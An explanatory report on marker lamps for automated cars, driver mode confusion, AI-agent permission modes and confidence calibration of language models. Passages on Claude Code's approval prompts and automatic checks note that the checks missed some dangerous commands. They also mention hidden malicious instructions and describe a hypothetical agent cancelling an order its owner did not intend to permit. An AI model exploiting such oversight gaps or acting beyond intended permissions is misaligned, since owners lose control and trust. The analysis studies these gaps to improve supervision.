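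NHTSA chose cyan so that people won't confuse it with other vehicle lights, as O'Neill (2026) explains in *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars*. The Chinese drafters had further reasons, including compatibility with foreign rules and what domestic suppliers can manufacture.

The UN's June draft gives limits for brightness in candelas. One candela is roughly the intensity of a candle.

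| Lamp | By day | By night |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 50 to 300 candelas | 10 to 125 candelas |
| Rear | 20 to 120 candelas | 4 to 42 candelas |

The lower limits keep the lamp visible, and the upper limits prevent glare. The range is wide. The light that reaches an observer's eye falls with the square of the distance, so a front lamp of 300 candelas looks as bright from 49 metres as one of 50 candelas does from 20 metres:

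300 / 49² ≈ 50 / 20² = 0.125 lux

Two cars could therefore both comply in daylight even though an officer could see one car's lamp from about two and a half times as far away as the other's. A test of whether people notice marker lamps should use the faintest lamp the rules allow.

Delegates have yet to agree on how to define day and night, which determines when a lamp must dim. Because the permitted day and night brightness ranges overlap, a manufacturer could avoid the question by using lamps of fixed brightness. On these figures, 100 candelas at the front and 30 at the rear would comply at any hour. Such lamps would be cheap and hard to get wrong, but only a third or a quarter as bright as the daytime maximum.

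### Position

Under the US proposal, a car may carry four to eight lamps, with one or two facing in each of the four directions. Potter adds that a single front or rear lamp must sit on the car's centreline, that a pair must match in height, and that manufacturers may not add further cyan lights along the body. These limits let people recognise the lamps by their pattern as well as their colour, and stop carmakers from using them as decoration.

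The US minimum height is 15 inches (381 millimetres), while the UN's June draft sets 250 millimetres. A bumper lamp 300 millimetres above the road would meet the UN draft but break the US rule. A manufacturer can satisfy both by mounting every lamp at least 381 millimetres high, but only if it knows both figures before it designs the bumper.

The disagreement over side lamps is more important. At the October 2025 session, the chair of the lighting group and representatives of France, Japan and European parts suppliers supported lamps visible from every direction, for the benefit of all road users as well as police. The June draft had made side lamps compulsory only on vehicles of certain lengths, and a September proposal to the task force made them optional. The police's need for marker lamps is a good reason to require side lamps, because an officer who wants to see what the person in the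 driver's seat is doing pulls up alongside, where a front or rear lamp may be hard to see.

The September proposal would also let manufacturers combine a marker lamp with a turn signal, according to GlobalAutoRegs, provided that the marker lamp goes out on the side where the signal is flashing. This makes the turn signal, the more important of the two, easier to see. But both the US and the Chinese drafts require all the marker lamps on a car to switch on and off together, so a car with combined lamps would break both rules whenever it signalled a lane change. The US proposal also requires manufacturers to keep marker lamps visually separate from other lights, which would avoid the problem but take up some space on the car.

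Some other open points concern unusual vehicles. A lorry's trailer can hide a lamp on the back of the cab, so the September proposal would extend the rules to trailers towed by automated vehicles. The task force also discussed farm vehicles and roof lamps at its March 2026 session, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary. A roof lamp is easier to see over other traffic, and many robotaxis already carry equipment on their roofs.

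### What a lit lamp means

Under the Chinese and UN drafts, the lamp is on while an ADS is driving. The US proposal adds a second condition, that no occupant has to watch the road. The two rules usually give the same result, but they differ when a company tests a robotaxi with an employee in the driver's seat who must watch the road and intervene if necessary. In that case, the lamp would be on only under the Chinese and UN drafts.

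In China, the lamp on that robotaxi would be on because a Level 4 system is active, but in the United States it would apparently be off because the employee is supposed to be watching. If a police officer saw him looking at his phone, a dark lamp would correctly suggest that something was wrong, while a lit one would suggest that he may look away. He is the main safeguard against a mistake by an unproven system, so the American definition serves police better. It is less useful after a crash, when they may want to know whether the computer was driving, but the car's records can show that.

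The definitions may also differ for a few seconds in an ordinary Level 3 car. If the system asks the driver to take over and she needs eight seconds to put down her book and take the wheel, the ADS is still driving during those seconds. Under the Chinese draft, the lamp goes out when the system disengages. Under the US proposal, it goes out as soon as somebody has to monitor the road, which could be when the system makes the request. NHTSA should settle this in the final text, because engineers need to know when the lamp should turn off.

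China's draft and the UN's June draft both require the car to control the lamp and forbid people to switch it on or off by hand. Without the ban, a driver using Level 2 assistance could turn the lamp on to watch a film undisturbed, and an owner tired of other drivers cutting in could turn it off. Automatic switching prevents both, as long as the lamp takes its signal from the ADS. It doesn't help when a lamp fails, because a failed lamp looks the same as one that is off because a person is driving. A standard could require the car to detect the failure and alert the driver, as many cars already do for a broken indicator.

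### How China's blue lamps lost their meaning

People can't rely on a marker lamp to show that a car is driving itself if cars without automated driving also use the lamp. This has happened in China with a similar lamp. In 2022, Li Auto put blue lights on the mirrors of its L9 to show that driver assistance was on. More than ten other carmakers followed, as China News Weekly recounts in *曾风靡一时的“小蓝灯”，被监管叫停* (2026). In the first half of 2025, carmakers fitted the lights to 755,000 passenger cars, 7.1 per cent of the market and about 12 times as many as a year earlier. Most of the cars had only Level 2 systems.

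Carmakers had a commercial reason to copy one another. A blue light looks good in a showroom or a short video, while driver assistance is invisible. Zhang Xiang, an industry official quoted in the Securities Daily article, said carmakers adopted the lamps mainly for marketing and that the lamps suggested a kind of priority on the road. Owners whose cars lacked the lamps could buy lamp kits online.

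In showrooms in a Chinese shopping mall, Smith saw cars from more than one manufacturer with turquoise lights beside the headlamps, along the bumper or on the mirrors, although none of the cars could drive itself. He had seen hardly any private cars with such lamps on the road. He was concerned that if some Level 2 cars have the lamp too, a police officer who sees it on a car with a person asleep behind the wheel can't tell whether that person should be awake.

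The blue lights also seem to have attracted the bullying that critics of marker lamps fear. Level 2 systems leave long gaps and brake when another car moves in, and Chinese owners joked that a blue light was an invitation to cut in. China News Weekly reports that some drivers followed or cut in front of marked cars to test the system. These anecdotes don't show how often this happened, and a survey of owners' online groups would probably overstate it. But they come from real traffic in which many people knew what the light meant, which was not the case in the Mercedes-Benz trials.

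In July 2026, the ministry stopped approving new passenger cars with the blue lights. *新车型全面禁用！工信部出手叫停智驾“小蓝灯* (2026), from the financial news site 金融界, reports that news of the halt came from people inside the car industry and that the ministry had published no formal document by 31 July. China's automotive standards institute cited glare at night and drivers cutting in. The ministry left open what to do about cars already on the road.

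Those older cars could spoil the new lamp. Blue and blue-green are neighbouring colours, and a driver who glances in a mirror at night may not distinguish them. Suppose that in 2028 China has 100,000 cars with the correct lamp, that 755,000 older cars still have blue ones, and that each lamp is on for the same share of the time. To someone who cannot tell the colours apart, a lit lamp would then mean automated driving only 12 per cent of the time:

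100,000 / (100,000 + 755,000) = 0.12

The number of older lamps is larger than 755,000, which covers only six months of production. The ministry could have the blue lights disabled during vehicle inspections, or require carmakers to turn them off with a software update where the design allows it. If it does neither, it should at least test whether ordinary drivers can tell the new colour from the old one at 50 metres in the dark.

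### Banning false lamps and false claims

China's lighting standard, GB 4785-2019, permits only white, red, yellow and amber lamps on the outside of a car, and none of the 26 types it permits is a lamp for driver assistance. Carmakers fitted blue driver-assistance lamps anyway for four years before test centres began to reject the cars in 2026.

The new draft is more explicit. 新华网's *国标拟新增自动驾驶系统标志灯要求 L2及以下禁用* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, says that a vehicle without a Level 3 system may not carry marker lamps. A car with both Level 2 and Level 3 features may carry them but must keep them off while it is using Level 2. Securities Daily reports that more than 70 per cent of new Chinese passenger cars in 2026 have Level 2 systems, so a rule that let Level 2 cars carry the lamps would have allowed them on most new cars.

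The Chinese draft also bans vehicle lamps from displaying human or animal faces, or any text other than illuminated logos. The aim is to stop drivers from distracting others with animated emojis. If regulators also apply the ban to external displays, a robotaxi could not show "STOPPING", even though text has been the clearest type of message in most comparisons. A narrower rule could ban messages chosen by owners but let automated vehicles show a short list of standard words.

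American law has a wider gap. Smith explains that Standard No. 108 forbids an additional lamp if it "impairs the effectiveness" of the lighting that the standard requires. A discreet turquoise strip on a Level 2 car may not impair that lighting. According to the Chinese comparison of the two drafts, the October proposal would help by reserving cyan marker lamps for vehicles with an ADS. But federal lighting standards mainly govern what companies make and sell, and state law governs most of what owners do to their own cars. A state that wants the lamp to be a reliable signal would need its own ban on fitting or using a false one.

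Stopping a seller is easier than catching drivers, because one online shop may supply thousands of owners. An officer has to find false lamps one car at a time, and cannot tell by looking whether a car has a Level 3 system. Smith recommends that regulators look out for turquoise on new, imported and retrofitted vehicles. A ban on selling the kits would prevent many of the retrofits.

A company can also mislead people without breaking any lighting rule, for example by advertising a Level 2 car as one that drives itself. A buyer who believes the advertisement may look away from the road whether or not the car has a lamp. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 prohibits marketing that is likely to confuse people about what a vehicle's automation can do. China's ministry has told makers of driver assistance not to exaggerate what their systems can do. These rules might also cover a turquoise lamp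 in a showroom, because it is there to impress buyers. But a court could decide that a lamp is equipment rather than advertising, so regulators should ban false lamps directly.

Wang Yu, an official at a Chinese productivity association, told National Business Daily that a marker lamp should light up only when responsibility for driving changes hands. By that test, a Level 2 system should never light one, because the driver always remains responsible. In 邱 (2026), *汽车自动驾驶系统标志灯将有统一标尺*, Hu Chuan of Shanghai Jiao Tong University similarly told Shanghai Securities News that a lamp needs one standard, one meaning and one set of conditions for its use.

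### What an optional lamp tells an observer

The UN, US and Chinese drafts would all let manufacturers leave the lamp off. To see how this affects the lamp's meaning, suppose that 10 per cent of 1,000 cars on a road are driving themselves, half of those show the lamp, and 2 per cent of the other cars show it falsely. These figures are only for illustration.

Of the 100 cars driving themselves, 50 have a lit lamp, as do 18 of the other 900. An observer therefore sees 68 lit lamps, 50 of which (74 per cent) are on cars driving themselves. Of the 932 cars without a lit lamp, 50 (about 5 per cent) are also driving themselves.

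The same calculation works for any set of figures. If a is the share of cars driving themselves, s the share of those that show the lamp and f the share of other cars that show it falsely, then:

chance that a lit car is automated = as / (as + (1 − a)f)

chance that an unlit car is automated = a(1 − s) / (a(1 − s) + (1 − a)(1 − f))

Making the lamp compulsory raises s, and enforcement against false lamps lowers f. The table compares the two policies if a compulsory lamp is on every automated car and never fails, and if enforcement cuts false lamps from 2 per cent of other cars to 0.1 per cent.

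| Rule | Lit car is automated | Unlit car is automated |
|---|---|---|
| Optional lamp, weak enforcement | 74% | 5% |
| Compulsory lamp, weak enforcement | 85% | 0% |
| Optional lamp, strong enforcement | 98% | 5% |
| Compulsory lamp, strong enforcement | 99% | 0% |

Enforcement does the most to make a lit lamp believable, but no amount of it can replace compulsory fitting, which does the most to make a dark lamp informative. Laws that require AI agents to identify themselves face the same problem, because readers can tell little about who wrote an unlabelled email if half of all agents leave the label off.

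### Compulsory lamps and traffic stops

A 5 per cent chance matters because officers do not choose cars at random. They look at the ones in which the driver seems to be doing something other than driving, and many of those are likely to be automated.

Suppose all 1,000 cars have somebody in the driver's seat. In the 100 that are driving themselves, 30 people are watching a film, which is lawful, and half of their cars have a lit lamp. Another 9 people are watching a film when they should be driving, in cars with no lamp. The officer therefore sees 24 film-watchers in unlit cars, 15 of them lawfully watching. If she stops all 24, more than 60 per cent of the stops will be mistakes, but if she stops none, she will miss 9 dangerous drivers. If lamps were compulsory, the 15 lawful film-watchers would also have lit lamps, and she would be justified in stopping any film-watcher in an unlit car.

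False lamps would still protect some offenders, probably the worst ones, because a person who pays for a fake lamp may well want to watch films at the wheel. If all 18 drivers with false lamps were doing that, the officer would see 33 film-watchers in lit cars under the optional rule, and only 15 of them, or 45 per cent, would be in cars that were driving themselves. With compulsory lamps, the share would be 30 of 48, or about 63 per cent. The 74 and 85 per cent in the table are averages over all lit cars, so they are too high for the ones police care about, where the driver is watching a film.

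Regulators should also remove false lamps before Level 3 cars become common, because false lamps do the most harm while automated cars are rare. If only 1 per cent of cars are driving themselves and the other figures stay the same, 1,000 cars include 5 with a true lamp and about 20 with a false one, so only 20 per cent of lit lamps indicate automated driving. To raise that share to 95 per cent, no more than about 1 in 3,800 of the other cars could have a false lamp. Once 10 per cent of cars are driving themselves, the limit is about 1 in 340. People who first learn that the lamp means little may go on ignoring it after it has become reliable.

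A rule making the lamp compulsory would normally apply only to new vehicles, so cars built earlier would stay unmarked for years unless their makers could add lamps. A regulator would also need to accept that some lamps will fail. If 1 per cent of compulsory lamps were broken, about 1 in 900 unlit cars would be driving itself, which is still far better than 1 in 19.

NHTSA's position that it lacks the evidence to require lamps is reasonable, given how little the trials have shown. But optional lamps can only show whether other drivers cut in more often, not how much a compulsory lamp would help police. A state could find out by requiring the lamp on every Level 3 car registered there for two years and counting how many drivers its officers stop for legally watching a film.

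## Showing a driver or supervisor who is in control

A marker lamp can show a police officer that a driver watching a film is allowed to look away from the road, but the driver has to know this herself before she looks away. Someone who supervises an AI agent likewise has to know whether it will ask before sending an email.

### How mode confusion happens

Mode confusion is a user's false belief about which level of automation is active. It can arise in any product with several modes. Suppose a driver is using Level 2 automation and touches the brake pedal, which switches the system off. A small dashboard icon changes from green to grey, but she doesn't notice because she is rightly watching the road. At the next bend she waits for the car to steer, even though the system and its display have both worked correctly.

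Researchers first studied confusion about automation modes in aircraft cockpits, according to *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO. A pilot might believe that the autopilot was holding the plane's altitude when it had switched to another mode. The report also covers broader misunderstandings, such as a driver thinking that cruise control is braking for traffic when the car is only slowing on a hill, or knowing that Level 2 automation is on without realising that it can't handle merging traffic. A mode icon can correct a mistake about which mode is on, but it does little for someone who misunderstands what the mode does.

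Early road studies used the Tesla Model S. Endsley recorded her own driving for six months, and her biggest problem was mode confusion. The lever for cruise control and automatic steering was just below the turn-signal lever, and several times the car sped up when she meant to change lanes. In *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, Banks and colleagues reported mode errors and overtrust, even though their drivers were alert and wanted to stay in control.

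Wilson and colleagues observed 21 drivers on a public highway for *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study* (2020). Some believed that Level 2 was on when the car was controlling only its speed, or nothing at all. They often learned of the mistake from a researcher or from the car's unexpected behaviour, rather than from the display. One man noticed that the large blue icon was missing only after he realised he was having to steer.

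### One car with three modes

Adding Level 3 to a car that already has Level 2 makes mode confusion more dangerous, because the driver may look away in Level 3 but not in Level 2. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, put 16 drivers in a Volvo on a highway in Gothenburg for about 45 minutes each. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and a simulated Level 3, in which a person hidden in the back seat drove. The researchers explained the modes beforehand.

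| What the driver did | Drivers (of 16) | Times observed |
|---|---|---|
| Took hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Kept hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Switched Level 2 off by accident | 3 | 6 |
| Was unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

A takeover request signals that the person must start driving again. Two of the three drivers who were unsure afterwards had expected the car to go back to Level 2, which they had been using before Level 3, but it went to manual. This is probably the most dangerous error in the table, since a driver who thinks the car is still steering may let go of the wheel.

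Not every error here was mode confusion. In two of the 11 hands-off cases, the driver's hands hovered by the wheel, as if testing the system, and some drivers may have forgotten the instructions. The study was also too small to give a reliable rate, since 3 of 16 is 19 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 43 per cent. All three cases of confusion after a takeover request followed the driver's first request, so practice may help. But an owner's first request will come in real traffic, with nobody in the back seat to keep the car on the road.

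Drivers still made errors with a newer display that the team had designed to make the driver's responsibilities more explicit. Each driver used both this display and an older one. All three drivers who were unsure after a takeover request were using the newer display at the time, and seven of the eleven hands-off cases also occurred with it. These numbers are too small to show that the newer display was worse.

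Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, a second paper on the same 16 drivers, blame drivers' preconceptions about what automation can do. That is plausible. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, found that many drivers misjudge which assistance features their own car has, and misleading advertising can only make this worse. But two displays are not enough to show that no display would work. A takeover request reading "Steer now, all assistance is off" would address the mistake that two of the drivers made.

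### When the driver knows the mode but not the job

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes in which the car displayed its mode correctly but the driver did not watch the road. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system with a hands-free mode and a hands-required mode, each with its own icon. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the first car hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio in February 2024 at about 75 miles per hour (120 km/h), killing the Honda's driver.

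The Ford's driver seems to have known which mode he was in. Earlier in the trip, BlueCruise had twice switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and shown an alert, and each time he applied force to the wheel within two seconds. He also told police that BlueCruise was on when he crashed. The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction caused by overreliance on the system, and did not blame mode confusion.

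The driver misunderstood his role. At Level 2, he was still responsible for noticing a stopped car. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles per hour, because false alarms could make the car brake for a sign or a bridge. The owner's manual did not mention this. A driver could therefore read the hands-free icon correctly and still not know that he had to brake for stopped cars himself at those speeds.

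The car also had a camera to check that he was watching the road. If a driver looked away for five seconds, a warning appeared, usually with a chime. If the driver still did not look up, a continuous sound and a vibration followed, and finally the car braked. But a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. In the five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the centre screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, with glances at the road of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classified him as attentive, although he was looking away for four of the five seconds.

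In the second crash, in Philadelphia a week later, a driver who had been drinking hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and two people died. She was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her posture in another Mach-E, the camera system classified looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, sets a stricter test for its top ratings. The system must warn drivers who look away for a total of ten seconds in any thirty, and the count resets only when they look at the road for at least two seconds. None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road would have reset the count. The NTSB wants American regulators to require similar warnings. These warnings would catch more distracted drivers, though a camera still can't detect whether someone looking at the road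 is thinking about it.

### How much warning a driver gets

At Level 3, a driver's safety depends on getting a takeover request in time. Ten seconds is a common figure. In the simulator used for *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020), for example, a voice told drivers to take over "in the next ten seconds". At 110 km/h, the car covers a long distance in that time:

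110 / 3.6 = 30.6 metres per second

30.6 × 10 ≈ 306 metres

UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. As adopted in 2020, it requires a dedicated visual signal for as long as the system is active. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the system must make the request more insistent within four seconds. It must keep driving for at least ten seconds after the request before it starts to stop the car, unless there is a severe fault.

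Ten seconds' notice is possible only for something the system knows about 306 metres ahead, such as a motorway exit on its map. If its sensors first detect a stopped lorry at 150 metres, the car will reach it in about five seconds. Someone reading a book can't be expected to put it down, understand the situation and steer round the lorry in that time. The system has to brake, and at a firm 5 metres per second squared it needs about 93 metres to stop:

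30.6² / (2 × 5) ≈ 93 metres

A takeover request is therefore a way of handing over the driving when conditions change, and is no substitute for emergency braking.

The wording of a takeover request matters as well as its timing. When van der Ploeg and colleagues tried a BMW with both Level 2 and Level 3 automation on a German motorway, it displayed "Personal Pilot ending soon" ahead of roadworks, without a countdown. The test driver took the message as an early reminder. When the takeover request followed, with a sound and flashing lights, he responded quickly because he happened to be watching the road. A countdown would have been more useful than "soon", at least where the system knows how much time is left.

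On another occasion, the traffic ahead sped up and the BMW signalled its driver to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond until he gripped the steering wheel firmly. This complied with Regulation 157, under which the accelerator can switch the system off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. The rule sensibly stops a stray foot from turning off the automation, but for a moment this driver wrongly believed that he had taken control. The researchers suggest a sound to prompt drivers in this position to grip the wheel. These anecdotes come from a few test drives, so they show how a handover can go wrong but not how often it does.

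### Permission modes for AI agents

An AI agent's permission mode determines what it can do without asking. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user to approve each command, pass each one through an automatic check, or skip both. Users can also write rules that allow certain commands without a prompt. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default on most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

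A change of mode is easy to notice when Claude Code goes back to asking the user questions, as it does after the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Other changes are easy to miss. Suppose a user once wrote a rule that allows all Python commands. The automatic mode ignores such broad rules, so it checks Python commands anyway. Before a delicate job, she switches to manual approval because she wants to see everything. Her old rule now applies again, so Python commands run without a question or a check, and she has less protection than before even though she believes she has more.

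Many users could have forgotten what they allowed an AI system to do without asking them. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off. These figures don't measure whether users remember what they allowed.

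### How carefully people check an agent's work

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

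Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This may be right, but more interruptions don't always mean closer supervision. Someone who approves each action has little need to interrupt, so interruptions would probably rise as people stopped approving each one, even if they paid less attention. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent), which does not show that they were catching dangerous actions.

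When Claude Code does ask, users approve 97 per cent of its requests. That rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. To find out whether people read the requests, researchers need a failure trial like the ones for pedestrian displays.

In a study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw a request showing a clearly dangerous command partway through a programming session. 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

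Testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they were not working on their own files. Some of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent may also have occurred because people who click through quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests. The company was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. Even so, if people were three times as careful with their own work, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

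In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. He also points out that the automatic check let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent evidence for the company's claims about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

Asking fewer, larger questions might help. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to run a single command. This suggests that they think more about plans, but it does not show that they catch more danger, because they may reject a plan when they prefer another approach. Carrying out a sound plan can also involve a harmful command that nobody sees until the agent runs it.

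### What carries over from cars

Mode confusion can happen with an agent much as it can in a car. Suppose the bakery owner has told her purchasing agent to ask before it sends anything. One morning she clicks "don't ask again" on a message to the mill. She thinks this covers one conversation, but it covers every message to every supplier. The agent later cancels a butter order without asking her. A line that stayed on the screen reading "Can email all suppliers without asking" would have given her a chance to notice. Putting it next to the button would have been better, because she was looking there when she made the mistake.

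The crashes and the Gothenburg study suggest that a mode's name is not enough. The bakery owner learns as little about her job from "Auto mode" as the driver in San Antonio learned about theirs from a hands-free icon. The display should describe what she still has to do, for example "You will not see orders under £500. Check the weekly total yourself."

A person can satisfy an approval request, like Ford's camera, without taking anything in. A 0.2-second glance reset the camera's timer, and a reflexive click approves a request. Software could measure how long a request stays open before the user clicks, or occasionally insert a harmless test request that the user should refuse. It would take a trial to learn whether these checks keep people attentive or just annoy them.

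The ten-second takeover does not suit AI agents well, because an agent can usually hold an order until its owner replies, while a car on a motorway cannot wait for its driver. Claude Code already stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on complex tasks as on the simplest ones. If a countdown runs out without a reply, an agent should not treat the silence as approval and send the order. It should also ask before starting a series of linked actions, so that it doesn't stop partway through, such as after cancelling one delivery but before booking its replacement.

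The error rates from cars do not carry over to AI agents either. A driver feels the car drift or fail to slow down, and Wilson's drivers often discovered their mistakes that way. An agent working in the background gives no such cue, and one person may be running several agents with different permissions. Mode confusion could therefore be more common with agents and last longer.

To measure whether users know what an agent can do without permission, a company could interrupt them during their normal work and ask which of five actions the agent could take at that moment without checking with them. It could then compare their answers with the actual settings, and repeat the test shortly after a change of mode. It should count the two kinds of wrong answer separately because their consequences differ. A user who wrongly expects the agent to check first may learn what it did only after it is too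 late to undo it, while the opposite mistake leads to an unexpected question that takes a few seconds to answer.

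## Showing how confident an AI system is

A bakery owner may know that her agent can order flour without asking, but she still has to decide which orders to check. If the agent showed how likely each order was to be right, she could spend her time on the doubtful ones. This helps only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, and if she acts on the difference. Researchers were testing confidence displays with drivers years before chatbots became common.

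### Confidence displays in cars

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a driving simulator whose dashboard showed a schematic uncertain face when the automation's confidence was low. Each person drove with and without the face display while doing other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers kept further from a collision with the display than without it. With the display, they also understood better that the automation could fail, yet they trusted it more.

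The same year, Helldin and colleagues tried seven bars on the dashboard, one for each level of uncertainty. According to Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than those without them, but took over the driving faster.

Kunze and colleagues then tested a finer display on 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car. For 20 minutes the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph through changing fog, while the driver did a visual search task on a tablet. For one group, the dashboard showed a heartbeat that rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog, because fog makes a car's sensors less reliable. At the end, in thick fog, the car came up behind a stopped vehicle and issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit the vehicle.

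Drivers with the heartbeat handled this better. At the most dangerous moment they were on average 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, and they swerved less sharply. They did not react significantly faster, so the benefit probably came from having already turned from the tablet to the road as the fog thickened. The other group could see the same fog but did not change where they looked.

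Drivers with the display spent about 12 per cent of their time looking at it before the takeover request, reported more effort, and completed fewer search tasks, even in clear air. A Level 3 driver who has to keep glancing at the dashboard gains little from being allowed to read. Kunze and colleagues suggest displays that people can notice without looking straight at them. At Level 2, the danger is that drivers could take a calm heartbeat as permission to stop watching the road.

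The experiment was also an easy test of the display, because the car failed only when the heartbeat was at its fastest. Real systems can fail when their confidence is high. The cruise control in the San Antonio crash was designed to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, so a heartbeat would not have warned the driver unless Ford had programmed it to show low confidence at high speed.

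### Calibration and discrimination

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and most agents, can give a confidence figure for almost any answer. Testers judge these figures on calibration (how closely they match the model's actual accuracy) and discrimination (whether right answers get higher figures than wrong ones).

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. A tester sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share right in each group, and averages the gaps by group size:

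expected calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

A score of zero is perfect. The measure does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, and the result depends on how the tester chooses the groups.

To measure discrimination, the tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and finds the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. This share is called the AUC, for "area under the curve". It is 0.5 if confidence is no better than chance at picking out right answers, and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

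The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

Suppose three assistants each answer ten questions and get six right.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
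| B | 95% on the six right answers, 80% on the four wrong ones | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| C | 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help a user choose which answers to check. Assistant B's figures perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, but a user who trusts those figures as stated will probably accept four wrong answers. Assistant B's calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.35.

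Poor discrimination is the harder fault to fix. A developer with enough records could fix B by relabelling its 80 per cent as something close to zero, but relabelling cannot fix A, because its right and wrong answers carry the same figure.

### How well current models judge themselves

Some models do about as well as a person on short questions. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking one of four options at random and always stating 25 per cent.

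The study's conclusion that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated is weakly supported, because the two leading models tied and the Brier score partly rewards accuracy. The differences between models are more useful to a designer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's older models, so switching to a newer model can make a confidence display less reliable.

The same stated confidence can also be more reliable from one model than from another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026), of the company Toryx, gave several models a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of 98 per cent, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 84 per cent.

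On very hard problems, an AI system's confidence figures can be far too high and still carry some information. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of resolving. The researchers removed unclear or already solved problems, leaving 87. The model's average forecast for these was 62 per cent, but it solved nine, or 10 per cent. Its Brier score of 0.35 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by forecasting 50 per cent every time.

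However, its AUC was 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75 per cent or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done better to start with the highest-rated ones. The AUC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, and a rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.52 to 0.91.

The way the model chose the problems probably made it look more overconfident than it is. Selecting the tasks with the highest confidence ratings also selects many whose ratings are too high. The same happens when an agent accepts only the jobs it predicts it will do well, so a designer should measure calibration on the jobs it accepts.

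### What users read into an answer

Most chatbots show no confidence figure, so people judge an answer by how it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well this works with 301 people and three older models. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. When people read the models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, their AUC was 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing.

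People also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers included many that were hard for the models, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. Somebody used to a chatbot that is usually right would expect a higher score.

People were more confident in explanations of roughly 60 to 115 words than in ones of 25 to 35 words, but they were no better at telling which answers were right. A designer who wants users to notice when a system is unsure should therefore keep uncertain answers short, because three paragraphs of fluent reasoning can outweigh an "I'm not sure" at the top.

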